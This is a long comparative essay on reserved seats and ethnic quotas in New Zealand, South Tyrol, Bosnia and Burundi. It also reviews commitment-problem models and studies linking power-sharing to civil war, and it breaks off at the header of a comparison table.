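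Te Pāti Māori replied that ACT was distracting voters from the right's own overhang campaign, and that the Crown needs the seats to honour the treaty that its authority to govern depends on. Jones points out that other countries with MMP have dealt with overhang differently and several official reviews in New Zealand have recommended changes. Parliament could, for instance, stay at 120 seats and give the other parties fewer list members. Chris Bishop, a National minister who had just lost his seat, blamed both sides' tactics and warned National that copying them would start "a race to the bottom".

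ACT is right that abolition would probably have removed both overhangs. In *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang* (2026), the pollster David Farrar estimated from the provisional results that National would probably have lost nine local seats, and perhaps four more, if voters on the Māori roll had been on the general roll. Labour won two of those nine in the final count anyway. Losing the other seven would have left National with 33 local seats, one fewer than its party vote entitled it to, and so no overhang. The estimate is rough because abolition would also require new boundaries.

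It also suggests that ACT's proposal would have hurt ACT's own side. With the same party votes and both overhangs gone, the coalition would have had about 59 of 120 seats. News Wire's *ACT may push for a referendum on scrapping New Zealand’s Māori seats* (2026), another AI-written report, says the political scientist Lara Greaves told RNZ that around 90 per cent of party votes in the Māori seats tend to go to the left, and that abolition could be "quite a silly move" for the right.

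In February, long before the overhang, New Zealand First had promised to campaign for a binding referendum. Its leader, Winston Peters, said that the arguments for "a separate franchise based on race have become irrelevant". This is a considerable change for a party that won all five Māori seats in 1996 and voted in 2019 for the first reading of a Labour member's bill to entrench them. The Greens proposed a similar bill in January 2026.

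National's leader, Christopher Luxon, has said the seats "don't make much sense" but has not made a referendum a priority or ruled one out. Opportunity opposes abolition, though *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?* (Rātana, 2026) leaves open whether the party would accept a referendum. Since the coalition needs at least one more vote, Opportunity could probably block the proposal for now.

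By early December the talks had almost stopped while the parties waited for recounts in the Wairarapa and Hamilton East seats. Winning either would give the coalition a bare majority without Opportunity, but National itself thought this unlikely. *How are coalition talks going?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that insiders expected no deal before Christmas. Opportunity had said it would walk away if its partners did not share its commitment to the treaty. The Electoral Commission was preparing for a possible second election early in 2027, which 47 per cent of respondents in one poll wanted.

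### Why an ordinary majority has left them alone

For most of their history, the Māori seats did little to limit the majority's power. Four members in a House of 80 could not block a law, and segregated voting kept most Māori votes out of every other contest. Some members called for abolition in the early 1900s, arguing that special representation was out of date. But Māori had no electoral rolls, so parliament would first have had to run a large enrolment campaign or take the vote away from Māori altogether. The guarantee therefore lasted partly because it was weak, and for decades it limited Māori as much as it protected them.

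That cannot explain why the seats survived after 1996, when the formula removed the ceiling. Under MMP, the seats still take little from anyone else. A Māori seat represents about as many people as a general one, and its voters have one party vote each, like everyone else. The party totals would be much the same without the seats, except when there is an overhang. By contrast, reserving 30 per cent of posts for Turkish Cypriots left fewer for Greek Cypriots for as long as the quota was in force.

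Party interests have also protected the Māori seats, though which party benefits has changed. Labour held all of them for half a century before New Zealand First took them. National promised before the 2008 election to abolish the seats. After the election it had a majority with ACT and another small party, but its leader, John Key, chose to bring in the Māori Party (now usually called Te Pāti Māori) as well, and agreed not to remove the seats without Māori consent. The seats had given Māori voters a party that National wanted as an ally. National also had a less obvious reason for caution, since by Farrar's estimate a separate roll keeps many left-leaning voters out of its marginal seats.

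The coalition that governed from 2023 to 2026 had a majority and no ally that favoured the seats, yet it did not abolish them. One likely reason is the reaction to ACT's Treaty Principles Bill, which would have redefined the treaty's place in law. Tens of thousands of people marched on parliament against the bill in November 2024, and the other parties, including ACT's partners, voted it down in April 2025. Greaves expects "considerable" protest against any attempt to remove the seats. The threat of protest can deter politicians from abolishing the seats even when the law makes it easy, but only while enough of them fear losing votes or public order over it.

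Population change has had little effect on whether the Māori seats survived. They lasted while the Māori population was declining and many Europeans expected Māori to die out, and they have lasted through rapid growth since. But population change did alter how much representation four seats gave Māori relative to their numbers, until parliament passed an ordinary law replacing the fixed number with a formula, without a political crisis.

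### The arguments now

Opponents can point to a large rise in Māori representation. On the preliminary count, 36 members of the new parliament were Māori, or about 27 per cent (Rātana (2026), in *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*). Māori are slightly less than 20 per cent of the population, so their representation ratio is about 1.4. Without the seven Māori seats, they would still have held about 23 per cent of the remaining seats, so the Māori seats are no longer needed for proportional representation of Māori in parliament.

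The seven reserved seats alone are 5.4 per cent of the 130, a ratio of about 0.27, almost the same as in 1867. The reserved seats were nearly all the representation Māori had then, but Māori now also use party votes and general seats as freely as anyone else.

Supporters reply that the number of Māori members does not show which voters they answer to. Half of New Zealand First's members are Māori, and the party wants a referendum on abolishing the seats. On the same count, National had five Māori members among 42. Māori politicians may hold any opinion, and most Māori members do not owe their places specifically to Māori voters. Parliament now has enough Māori members to resemble the population, which meets the purpose of the seats if that purpose is descriptive. But no number of Māori on party lists would let Māori voters choose and dismiss some members themselves.

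The present surplus also has no legal protection. It depends on which candidates the parties choose and how high they place them on their lists. If a party found Māori candidates less useful, it could choose fewer, but the reserved seats would still guarantee a minimum. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the seats as insurance, though it would also justify keeping almost any guarantee forever.

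Another objection, made in 1902 by Frederick Pirani, a European member, is that separate rolls encourage other politicians to neglect Māori. This was largely true then, but the party vote has since weakened the argument, because even National gains from winning party votes in the Māori seats. The argument still has some force in local contests. Farrar estimates that adding Māori-roll voters in East Cape would turn National's 16-point lead into an 18-point deficit, so its candidate would probably lose without seeking their votes. Merging the rolls might give Māori influence over a dozen general seats in exchange for control of seven of their own. Horowitz's preference for electoral rules that make candidates seek votes across communities supports that exchange, but Māori voters can already make it individually by joining the general roll, and more of them are switching to the Māori roll instead.

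Critics also say that the law should not sort voters by descent. The separate roll does so, although joining it is voluntary and gives no one a second vote. Supporters reply that Māori are one of the two parties to the treaty on which the state rests, and that the seats recognise that status rather than compensate for small numbers. On this view, the seats did not lose their justification when Māori passed a proportional share of parliament. People who think the treaty only gave all individuals the same rights will see little reason for the seats.

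The proposed referendum would put that disagreement to an electorate in which more than four-fifths of people are not Māori. ACT and New Zealand First regard a national vote as the fairest way to decide a constitutional question. The Spinoff points out that the vote could go against the seats even if Māori overwhelmingly supported them. An ordinary act of parliament could also override Māori support, since the non-Māori majority elects most of parliament. One alternative would be to require a separate majority of voters on the Māori roll, which would in effect give the community a veto over abolition, a protection the seats have never had.

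## South Tyrol, Bosnia and Burundi: quotas recalculated, frozen or put up for review

South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in northern Italy, has divided public jobs among three language groups since the 1970s, in proportion to their sizes at the latest count. Bosnia has given three peoples equal shares of its presidency and upper house since 1995, regardless of their numbers. Burundi also adopted fixed shares after a civil war, but its 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to decide whether to keep them.

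### South Tyrol: jobs that follow the count

Italy took South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, when almost nine in ten of its people spoke German. People in a few valleys speak Ladin, an old Romance language. The Province of Bolzano's *One region, three languages* recounts that Mussolini later encouraged southern Italians to move there. By 1961 Italian speakers were about a third of the population. They held most of the state's jobs in the province, on the railways and in the post and tax offices. After a bombing campaign by German-speaking separatists and long negotiations between Italy and Austria, Italy granted the province wide self-government in 1972.

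Under the job quota set out in a 1976 decree, each language group receives a share of posts equal to its share of declarations at the latest count. The quota applies to new appointments, so nobody loses a job when a group's share falls. The police and armed forces are exempt, and schools choose teachers by the language they teach in. *Aktuelles und Publikationen*, from the provincial statistics office ASTAT, lists 44,039 employees in local administration, 5,842 in state offices and 1,240 on the railways and in the postal service. If the quota covered every job in local administration, one percentage point would equal about 440 jobs.

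Residents make two declarations. An anonymous one sets the shares. ASTAT's *Informationskampagne Campagna informativa*, the leaflet for the latest count, invited every Italian citizen living in the province on 30 September 2023 to choose Italian, German or Ladin online. The other declaration carries the person's name. A court keeps it in a sealed envelope, and applicants for quota jobs need a certificate of it. Officials do not check whether it matches the language the person speaks at home. To stop people from switching groups for a single vacancy, the law lets them change only after five years, and the change takes effect two years later.

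The encyclopedia article *South Tyrol* gives the 2024 results as 57.6 per cent of all residents for German, 22.6 for Italian and 3.7 for Ladin. The quota excludes the other 16.1 per cent, so the groups' shares of the jobs are about 69, 27 and 4 per cent. The article describes the remainder as mainly recent immigrants. Istat (2026), the national statistics office, counted 15,877 foreign residents in the city of Bolzano, 27.4 per cent of the province's foreign residents, which implies about 57,900 in the whole province, or roughly 11 per cent of its people. Most of the other 5 per cent are probably Italian citizens who made no valid declaration.

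Italian speakers' share of the three groups fell from about 33 per cent in 1971 to 26 per cent in 2011, then rose slightly. If the decree had frozen the 1971 shares, Italian speakers would now have a representation ratio of about 1.24 in public jobs. Instead, their entitlement shrank with their share. They had started with far more of the state's jobs than even their 1971 share would give them, and many resented the loss. In 1985 the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement, which opposed the autonomy settlement, became the largest party in the city of Bolzano.

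The quota survived that reaction, though recalculation may be only part of the reason. South Tyrol is Italy's wealthiest province, and Austria monitored the settlement. German speakers are a majority in the province but a tiny minority in Italy, so neither large group could expect to dominate the other completely. The groups' shares have also moved by less than a percentage point since 2011, and the formula has not yet been tested by a shift as large as Lebanon's or Fiji's.

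### People who fit no group

The most persistent objection comes from people who do not want to choose a group. Alexander Langer, a Green politician from the province, refused to declare one in 1981 and 1991, arguing that the count forced bilingual people and mixed families to take sides. In 1995 officials rejected his candidacy for mayor of Bolzano because he had made no declaration. Since 1991 people have been able to register as "other", but they must still attach themselves to one of the three groups for the quota. This applies to the child of a German-speaking mother and an Italian-speaking father, and to a naturalised citizen who grew up speaking Albanian.

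The *Autonomy Report* (2025) from Eurac Research, an institute in Bolzano, links the "extensive rights" that citizens enjoy under autonomy to declaring membership of a group, and adds that everyday society is more diverse than the three groups suggest. The declaration is voluntary in law, but anyone who declines it gives up quota jobs and the chance to stand for the provincial council. This does not satisfy people who object to the groups themselves, though supporters can fairly say that a free choice is milder than classification by descent. South Tyrol has no neutral option like New Zealand's general roll, which Māori who dislike separate representation can join while keeping all their other political rights.

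### Bosnia: a third each, whatever the numbers

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina is an annex to the Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war of 1992–95. It divides the country into two Entities, the mostly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mostly Serb Republika Srpska. Voters in the Federation elect one Bosniak and one Croat to a three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect one Serb. The upper chamber of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Citizens who belong to none of these groups, or who decline an ethnic label, are "Others" and can hold none of these posts.

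The table gives each people's representation ratio in both bodies, using the census shares given in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025).

| | Population, 1991 | Population, 2013 | Ratio on 1991 figures | Ratio on 2013 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosniaks | 43.5% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Serbs | 31.2% | 30.8% | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Croats | 17.4% | 15.4% | 1.92 | 2.16 |
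| Others | 7.9% | 3.7% | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares therefore gave the groups unequal representation per person when the parties signed, as in Cyprus. Population change has since widened the gap only moderately, as it has under Lebanon's parity.

Population shares changed far more within each Entity, mostly because of expulsion and flight during the war. Between the 1991 and 2013 censuses, the Bosniak share of Republika Srpska fell from 28 to 14 per cent, and the Serb share of the Federation fell from 17.6 to 2.5 per cent. The Entities' constitutions therefore allocate posts in their public institutions according to the 1991 census until refugees and displaced people have returned. This entitles Serbs in the Federation to about seven times as many posts as their 2013 share would give them, and Bosniaks in Republika Srpska to twice as many, but public employers have rarely come close to these targets.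 There is still a good reason to keep the 1991 figures, because a quota based on the 2013 census would reward the forces that drove people out.

### What the Strasbourg court decided

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they could not stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. In *Sejdić and Finci* (2009) the court found their exclusion discriminatory because it had no objective and reasonable justification. The judges accepted that the arrangement had helped to end a war and did not ask Bosnia to give up power-sharing, but they held that sharing power among three peoples did not require excluding everyone else completely.

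Later judgments reached the same result for a woman who described herself only as a citizen, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska and a Serb living in the Federation. The Bosniak and the Serb belonged to recognised peoples but lived in the wrong Entity to stand for the presidency. On the 2013 figures, about 390,000 people, or 11 per cent of the population including children, were either Others or lived in an Entity that does not fill their people's seat.

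Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo who advised a member of the presidency, complained to the European Court of Human Rights as a voter rather than a would-be candidate. Because he lived in the Federation, he could not vote for the Serb member of the presidency and had no influence over the five Serb members of the House of Peoples. In August 2023 a chamber of the court ruled six to one that this was discrimination. The Bosnian government's representatives asked the court's 17-member Grand Chamber to rehear the case, and on 25 June 2025 the Grand Chamber declared the application inadmissible.

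Part of the reason was Kovačević's conduct. He had accused the court's then president of pressing other judges to accept the government's request. He had also asked Sarajevo's city council to delete the word "Croat" from his official profile, then sent the court a printout in which the field was blank.

The court's other ground matters more for quotas. A person who alleges discrimination must show that they were treated worse than someone in a similar position. Kovačević compared himself with voters in Republika Srpska but admitted that the constitution limited their choices too. The court wrote that a complaint about rules that restrict every voter "defies the very logic of a complaint of discrimination". It concluded that he wanted to change the electoral system in general and had not shown that it harmed him personally.

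Joseph Marko, who had appeared for Kovačević, warned in *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the decision could in effect overrule the earlier judgments and shield strict ethnic quotas elsewhere in Europe. Popović replied in *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Marko had given an incomplete picture of why the application failed.

Marko was writing before the court released its full reasons on 1 October (European Court of Human Rights, *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2025). Those reasons do not support his larger fear. The judges acknowledged that the same rules had already breached the rights of candidates, and they treated the right to vote separately, as does Strasbourg Observers (2025). A Roma or Jewish candidate would presumably still win in court. A voter's case is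 now harder but perhaps not hopeless, since the court accepted in 2016 that the Bosniak in Republika Srpska was a victim both as a candidate and as a voter.

### Why the constitution has not changed

Unlike *Kovačević*, the *Sejdić and Finci* ruling required Bosnia to change its constitution, but the court cannot make the change itself. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the lower house and the approval of the House of Peoples, where three of a people's five members can declare a proposal destructive of their people's vital interest. The proposal then needs a majority among the members of each people. Politicians who hold the reserved posts must therefore agree to open them to others.

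They also want different things in return. Any voter in the Federation may vote in the contest for the Croat member of the presidency, and Bosniaks there outnumber Croats by about three to one, so Croat parties want to stop Bosniaks from choosing that member. Serb parties resist anything that might weaken Republika Srpska, while many Bosniak politicians would like fewer ethnic posts. Letting Roma and Jews stand would be a small change in itself, but each side has tended to make its agreement part of a larger bargain.

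Outside pressure has been persistent but fairly weak. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the court's judgments, passed five interim resolutions on the matter between 2011 and 2023. In 2019 the European Commission listed the reform among its priorities for Bosnia to join the European Union. But the EU made Bosnia a candidate in 2022 and agreed to open negotiations in 2024, although the constitution had not been changed.

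The general election of 4 October 2026 was the fifth since *Sejdić and Finci* to be held under the same restrictions. International observers again reported discriminatory limits based on ethnicity and residence in ODIHR's *Genuine competition in Bosnia and Herzegovina’s elections in fragmented political environment* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had welcomed a new working group on constitutional amendments. But nationalist parties did well in the election, according to RFE/RL's *Nationalist Parties, Dodik Dominate Bosnian Election Amid Low Turnout*, so an early agreement looks unlikely.

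Ordinary legislation is also blocked. The House of Peoples cannot meet unless a majority of each people's members attends, so three members of one people can prevent a session by staying away. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) says that politicians used this rule to hold up every law the lower house had recently passed, including laws needed for the EU negotiations. State institutions ran on temporary financing throughout 2025 and again from January 2026.

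The High Representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement, argues that the system "could function well enough if there were the will to make it work". That may be true, but a rule that lets three people close a chamber makes obstruction very easy for politicians who lack that will. The High Representative can get round some blockages, which nobody in Cyprus could do in 1963. In February 2026, after the finance minister would not release money for new voting equipment, the High Representative authorised the minister's deputy to sign the order. This power keeps the state running, but it also lets local politicians leave hard decisions to someone else.

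### Burundi: quotas with a review clause

Most estimates put Burundi's people at about 85 per cent Hutu, 14 per cent Tutsi and 1 per cent Twa. The figures go back to colonial times, and no government since independence has published an ethnic count. Tutsi officers ruled for most of the period from 1966 to 1993, and in 1972 the army killed at least 100,000 Hutu by most estimates. In 1993 Tutsi soldiers murdered Melchior Ndadaye, the first elected Hutu president. Around 300,000 people died in the civil war that followed. The Arusha peace agreement of 2000 and the constitution of 2005 then set these shares:

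| | Hutu : Tutsi | Hutu ratio | Tutsi ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and lower house | 60 : 40 | 0.71 | 2.86 |
| Senate and army | 50 : 50 | 0.59 | 3.57 |

Each chamber also has three Twa members. The high Tutsi ratios reflect fear on both sides. Hutu wanted to end Tutsi control of the army, and Tutsi wanted enough soldiers in it to prevent a massacre of their people.

The electoral law also required parties to mix their lists, with no more than two of any three consecutive candidates from the same ethnic group. If the result still missed 60:40, officials added members to correct it. Vandeginste and Raffoul find that the quotas helped make ethnicity less prominent in politics after the war. The crisis of 2015 gives some support to this finding. President Pierre Nkurunziza, a Hutu, faced mass protests and a failed coup when he sought a third term, but the general who led the coup was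 also Hutu and had fought in the same rebel movement as Nkurunziza.

Burundi's 2018 constitution kept the ethnic quotas but removed much of their force. Under the previous constitution, ordinary laws needed a two-thirds majority in the lower house, so Tutsi members, who held 40 per cent of the seats, could block them by voting together. Ordinary laws now need only a simple majority, which Hutu members can provide alone. The new constitution also ended smaller parties' right to a share of cabinet posts.

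Article 289 then put the quotas up for review. The Senate of Burundi quotes it as allowing five years to evaluate them in order "to end or extend the system of ethnic quotas" in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary, a list that does not include the army. The five years began once the new constitution's institutions were in place. The old elected bodies stayed on until the 2020 elections (Egmont Institute, 2020), so the period ended around the middle of 2025.

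The Senate opened its review on 31 July 2023, after three of the five years had passed. Its speaker, Emmanuel Sinzohagera, said the review was not meant to restore ethnic divisions. Senators then held hearings around the country. The state news agency, ABP (2023), reported that officials, civil society groups and churches gave their views at a September hearing in the northern province of Kirundo. At a hearing in Gitega, party and civil society representatives disagreed over whether to abolish the quotas, according to Le Renouveau.

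Raffoul and Ndayiragije, in *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, found disagreement about whether Burundi still needs quotas and what should happen before they end. They thought a review in good faith could help Burundians agree on a shared future. But there is little public record of any outcome, and no clear sign that the Senate has formally ended or extended the quotas.

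### Do the quotas still protect anyone?

The CNDD-FDD, a mainly Hutu party that grew out of the largest rebel movement, has governed Burundi since 2005. In June 2025 it won all 100 directly elected seats in the lower house. UPRONA, the ruling party under Tutsi military rule, fell from two seats in 2020 to none. Such results hardly affect the Tutsi share of seats, because the CNDD-FDD can fill the quota with its own Tutsi members. Those members owe their seats to the party's leaders and can lose those seats if they defend Tutsi interests too openly.

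Vandeginste and Raffoul conclude that the ruling party has evaded and eroded the quotas. The quotas were meant to protect a minority from the state, but in 2018 the government also used them to control independent employers. It ordered foreign aid organisations to hire staff in a 60:40 ratio and to report their employees' ethnicity. At least one large charity left rather than comply.

Burundi's quotas still give Tutsi public jobs and a route into the ruling party, and a mixed army is harder to use against one ethnic group than an army drawn only from the other. This protection is uncertain, however, since human rights investigators reported that Tutsi soldiers from the old army were killed or disappeared after 2015.

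Ethnic quotas can guarantee seats in parliament for both Hutu and Tutsi, but not for opponents of the government. They therefore offer nothing to its main rivals, who are now Hutu. AGNews reported in a headline on 1 December 2026 that the electoral commission had excluded Agathon Rwasa, the leading Hutu opposition figure, from the next presidential race. The vote is due on 3 May 2027, according to Iwacu's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l’homme au Burundi* (2026).

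### The price of each design

Recalculating quotas depends on a degree of trust that many divided countries lack. South Tyrol has to sort people by group to run its quota, so every new count makes residents think of themselves as members of a group, and the group that has shrunk loses jobs. The province can tolerate this because both sides accept the results. Bosnia probably could not do the same. Its 2013 census led to almost three years of argument over whether to include people who mostly lived abroad, and when the state published the results in 2016, Republika Srpska rejected them. In Burundi, where soldiers and militias have killed people for their ethnicity, even a list of employees by group is frightening.

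Bosnia's system avoids recounting but leads to deadlock and exclusion, though equal shares alone do not cause either. Parliament could let Others compete for the presidency while keeping the vetoes, or weaken the quorum rule while keeping five seats for each people. The first change would meet much of the court's objection, and the second would make obstruction harder. Both are difficult because every people can block a change to any part of the package.

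Burundi's review could offer a way out of that trap, but it leaves the protected minority unsure how long its protection will last. If the five-year period is a true end date, the quotas will lapse unless the majority agrees to renew them, whereas if it only requires a review, they will continue until someone abolishes them. The sentence in Article 289 that sets the period does not specify which applies, and the ambiguity helps whoever controls the Senate. Tutsi hold half the Senate's seats by law, but the ruling party chooses most of the people who fill those seats.

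The timing also fits Horowitz's explanation of why guarantees rarely have time limits. In 2000 Tutsi leaders still had the army's support, and the Arusha agreement set no five-year limit on the cabinet and parliamentary quotas. The review clause came in 2018, when the CNDD-FDD no longer needed the Tutsi leaders' consent.

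## What decides whether a fixed guarantee lasts

A community that expects to grow weaker can foresee a reversal like Burundi's when it signs a settlement, and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to a war, but the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep the bargain.

### The model of shifting power

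*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general form of the argument, which the political scientist James Fearon had applied to ethnic conflict in 1998. A simple version has two periods, now and later. Let V be the value of controlling the state and c what each side would lose by fighting a war. The weakening community's chance of winning a war is p now and q later, and it weights the future by d, a number below 1. The most its rival can hand over today is everything there is to share today, which counts as 1.

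Fighting now is worth pV − c. If the community waits, it gets at most 1 today. Later it gets only what it could win by fighting then, because a stronger rival has no need to offer more. It therefore fights now if

pV − c > 1 + d(qV − c).

Suppose V = 10, c = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.6, so that war now is worth 5. If q falls to 0.3, waiting is worth 2.8 and the community fights. If q is 0.55, waiting is worth 5.05 and the community keeps the peace by a narrow margin. It fights if q is below about 0.544, so a drop of less than six percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

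The community in this example fights only because it doubts that a peaceful division would last, not because anyone is mistaken or vindictive. War leaves the two sides with 2 less between them, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Powell's reasons why promises fail include the absence of the rule of law and the inability of one Congress to bind another. Entrenchment, vetoes and foreign guarantors are meant to make the promise binding by keeping the community's later share above what its later strength would win. But the further the share is above that level, the more the rival gains by breaking the promise.

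Powell's own condition for war is harder to meet, because the rival can leave the community as much as possible without doing worse than it would by fighting. War would cost the rival 1 as well, so it could leave qV + c instead of qV − c. With the same numbers, the community still fights if q falls to 0.3, since fighting is worth 5 and the rival would leave it at most 4.6. But war now requires q to fall below about 0.34. The drop needed to cause a war rises from about 6 points to about 26 simply because a different side keeps the savings from peace. The numbers therefore illustrate the mechanism and cannot predict how large a shift any real country could survive.

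Both versions require a large, rapid shift in power, but populations seldom shift that quickly. If two communities start equal in size and one grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster, the other's share of the population falls by 6 points in about 16 years and by 26 points in about 77. If power followed population, the two sides would have time for many small adjustments. The danger is greater where a slow change in numbers can cause a sudden change in power, as can happen in an election when a community becomes a majority of voters.

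Another of Fearon's results, which Powell reworks, concerns bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground on a border. Each concession strengthens the side that receives it. In the model, the other side still keeps conceding and never fights, as long as each concession shifts the odds only slightly. It may fight when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift them a great deal. Powell finds that this shift has to be fairly large if war is destructive. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the odds must shift by at least 25 points before war is certain.

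A community usually loses less future bargaining power by giving up some reserved seats than by giving up a veto. When Lebanon's Christians moved from six-elevenths of the seats to half, they gave up less than five percentage points and could still bargain over the next change. In 1963 Makarios asked the Turkish Cypriots to give up their vetoes and separate majorities in one package. Had they agreed, they would have had no constitutional means of stopping a further demand.

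The model treats each community as a single actor, although some of the worst fighting late in Lebanon's civil war was within communities, and Fiji's indigenous army overthrew the government that most indigenous voters had chosen. It assumes that everyone knows the odds, which is unlikely in a country that refuses to hold a census. It also gives a weakening community only two choices and leaves out emigration, which many Indo-Fijians chose.

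The model also does not explain why a side that is growing stronger would start a conflict. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in models of this kind, rising states wait because their position improves with time, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Cyprus poses a similar difficulty, because the majority pushed to change the constitution even though it had little reason to fear the future.

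### Population shifts and civil war

In *Ethnic Demographic Transitions and Civil War*, Toft (2007) directly tested the link between population change and war. She sorted 588 cases from 1945 to 1994 into nine types, according to whether the majority's and the minority's shares of the population rose, fell or stayed about the same. In 471 cases (80 per cent), neither share changed much. She then estimated the odds of civil war from the 376 to 395 cases with enough data, counting a conflict as a civil war if it averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

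Faster change was generally associated with more war. The speed of change in the majority's share had a statistically significant effect in all six of her models, and the speed of change in the minority's share did in four. The results for the direction of change were less clear. Where the majority shrank and the minority's share held steady, the odds of war were roughly five to seven times as high as in the comparison cases, most of which were static. This estimate rests on only 29 cases.

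The pattern closest to Lebanon's, a shrinking majority and a growing minority, had no significant effect, and the estimated effect was close to zero. Yet *Demographic Shifts and Civil Conflict* (2007), the Wilson Center's account of a talk by Toft, reports that she named it as one of two worrying patterns. The evidence was also weak for the other, a growing majority and a shrinking minority. Toft left out religious groups because she thought the data on them inadequate, and her figures exclude refugees because governments do not count them as citizens. Her results therefore cannot settle the argument over Lebanon, where the communities are religious and Palestinian refugees were central to the war.

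Toft's analysis also does not compare minorities with and without guaranteed seats. It gives some reason to think that rapid population change is dangerous, but it cannot show whether a frozen guarantee increases or reduces that danger.

### Power-sharing and renewed war

Research on power-sharing has the opposite gap, covering the guarantees but mostly ignoring population change. *Power-sharing*, by Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, uses a dataset by Kaare Strøm, Scott Gates and others on the formal rules of 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. It adds data on which ethnic groups actually held executive power and leaves out countries where ethnicity plays no part in politics. Its measure of inclusive rules covers reserved seats, reserved executive posts, mandatory grand coalitions, mutual vetoes and requirements for a mixed army.

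Such rules brought more groups into government but had no significant overall effect on the outbreak of ethnic war (a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year). Including more groups made rebellion by excluded groups less likely, but it made fighting among the partners in government more likely by a similar amount, so the two effects cancelled out. The data contained 35 outbreaks involving excluded groups and 15 among partners, so the second estimate in particular depends on few wars.

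Formal rules seemed to matter only when they changed who held power. Bormann and colleagues found little sign that a guarantee on paper, such as a promise of future seats, calms people by itself. Cyprus keeps 24 seats empty for Turkish Cypriots, which is an extreme case of a rule that isn't put into practice. Peace agreements often produce milder cases. Bormann and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson that the parties carried out about 75 per cent of political power-sharing pacts, 55 per cent of territorial ones and only 34.5 per cent of military ones, the kind that promise a community a share of the army.

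*Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) examines both new and renewed civil wars and finds that only rules that restrain the government, such as guarantees of civil liberties and independent courts to enforce them, lowered the risk in general. Bormann and colleagues add that, in the same study, inclusive rules also helped in countries that had recently been at war. Gates and colleagues argue that restraints on government protect ordinary people from repression, whereas quotas mainly benefit politicians. An ordinary Tutsi in Burundi may well gain more from a fair court than from another Tutsi minister who owes the job to the ruling party.

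Juon's *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity* (2020) comes closest to the subject of fixed quotas. Using data on 180 countries since the Second World War or independence, it distinguishes corporate power-sharing, which names the groups, from liberal power-sharing, which does not. Corporate rules reduced the risk of conflict involving the groups they included, but provoked a backlash from others. Liberal rules had only weak effects on grievances and conflict.

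Juon's *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (2023) adds a reason for this. Explicit recognition in a constitution eases a minority's grievances more than other forms of power-sharing do, but it also makes people more alert to how their group is doing compared with others. Very small groups may be left out altogether. Sciena's profile of Juon, *Power-sharing and its side effects*, gives the example of Jews and Roma in Bosnia.

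Juon expected corporate rules to become more dangerous over time, as they hardened ethnic divisions and gave each group the means to organise. He found only limited support for this, which weakens Horowitz's objection that guarantees entrench the conflict they are meant to manage. The finding does not show whether a quota becomes more dangerous as it matches the population less closely, since the population's makeup may not change as the quota ages.

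The usual alternative to a frozen quota is proportional representation. Bormann and Hug (2025), in *Probing PR*, found no evidence that it leads politicians to share executive power, and only weak evidence that it reduces conflict in other ways. *Power-Sharing in Post-Conflict Societies* is more favourable. It attributes more durable peace after civil wars to proportional elections with closed party lists, mainly because they led to better government and public services. The two studies cover different kinds of country, so both may be right. But a shrinking community that exchanges its quota for proportional seats has little reason to expect to keep its place in the cabinet.

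### Quotas go where trouble is expected

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments tend to adopt quotas where war has just ended or seems likely. Countries with quotas may therefore have more conflict even if the quotas help.

The bias can also run the other way. A government may bring in the groups it fears most to buy them off, in which case a simple comparison will understate the benefits of sharing power. The comparison will overstate them if the government instead shuts those groups out for fear that a dangerous partner inside the cabinet could stage a coup. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, included the government's choice in his statistical model, using worldwide data on individual ethnic groups. He found that governments do share power where they expect trouble, and that sharing it still reduces conflict.

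His correction depends on his having described the government's choice properly, but it is not the only evidence. Gent writes, in a review of a later book by Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig, that the book provides a good deal of evidence that sharing power in practice makes civil war less likely. Both works study what governments do rather than what constitutions guarantee, which may be why their findings are more optimistic than those of research on formal rules.

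Case histories show that cause and effect can be hard to separate even within one war. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces the events leading to 15 major civil wars since the end of the Cold War. In nine, an excluded group organised against its exclusion and the government responded with indiscriminate force or an inconsistent mix of concessions and refusals. In the other six, an earlier armed conflict had produced the exclusion. Because all 15 cases ended in war, they cannot show how often exclusion leads to war, but they show that the order of events in a dataset may be misleading, since exclusion recorded before a war may itself result from an earlier conflict.

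Researchers also tend to study guarantees with striking outcomes. Lebanon and New Zealand attract attention because their arrangements lasted so long, and Cyprus because its constitution failed so quickly. Researchers are much less likely to have written about a quota that a small country quietly dropped after one election.

### Seven guarantees compared

The table shows the representation ratio of one community in each place, at the start and later. The fourth column shows the approximate change in that community's population share, in percentage points per decade.

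| Place and community | Ratio at the start | Ratio later | Population change per decade | Army | Veto | How the guarantee can change | Outside guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
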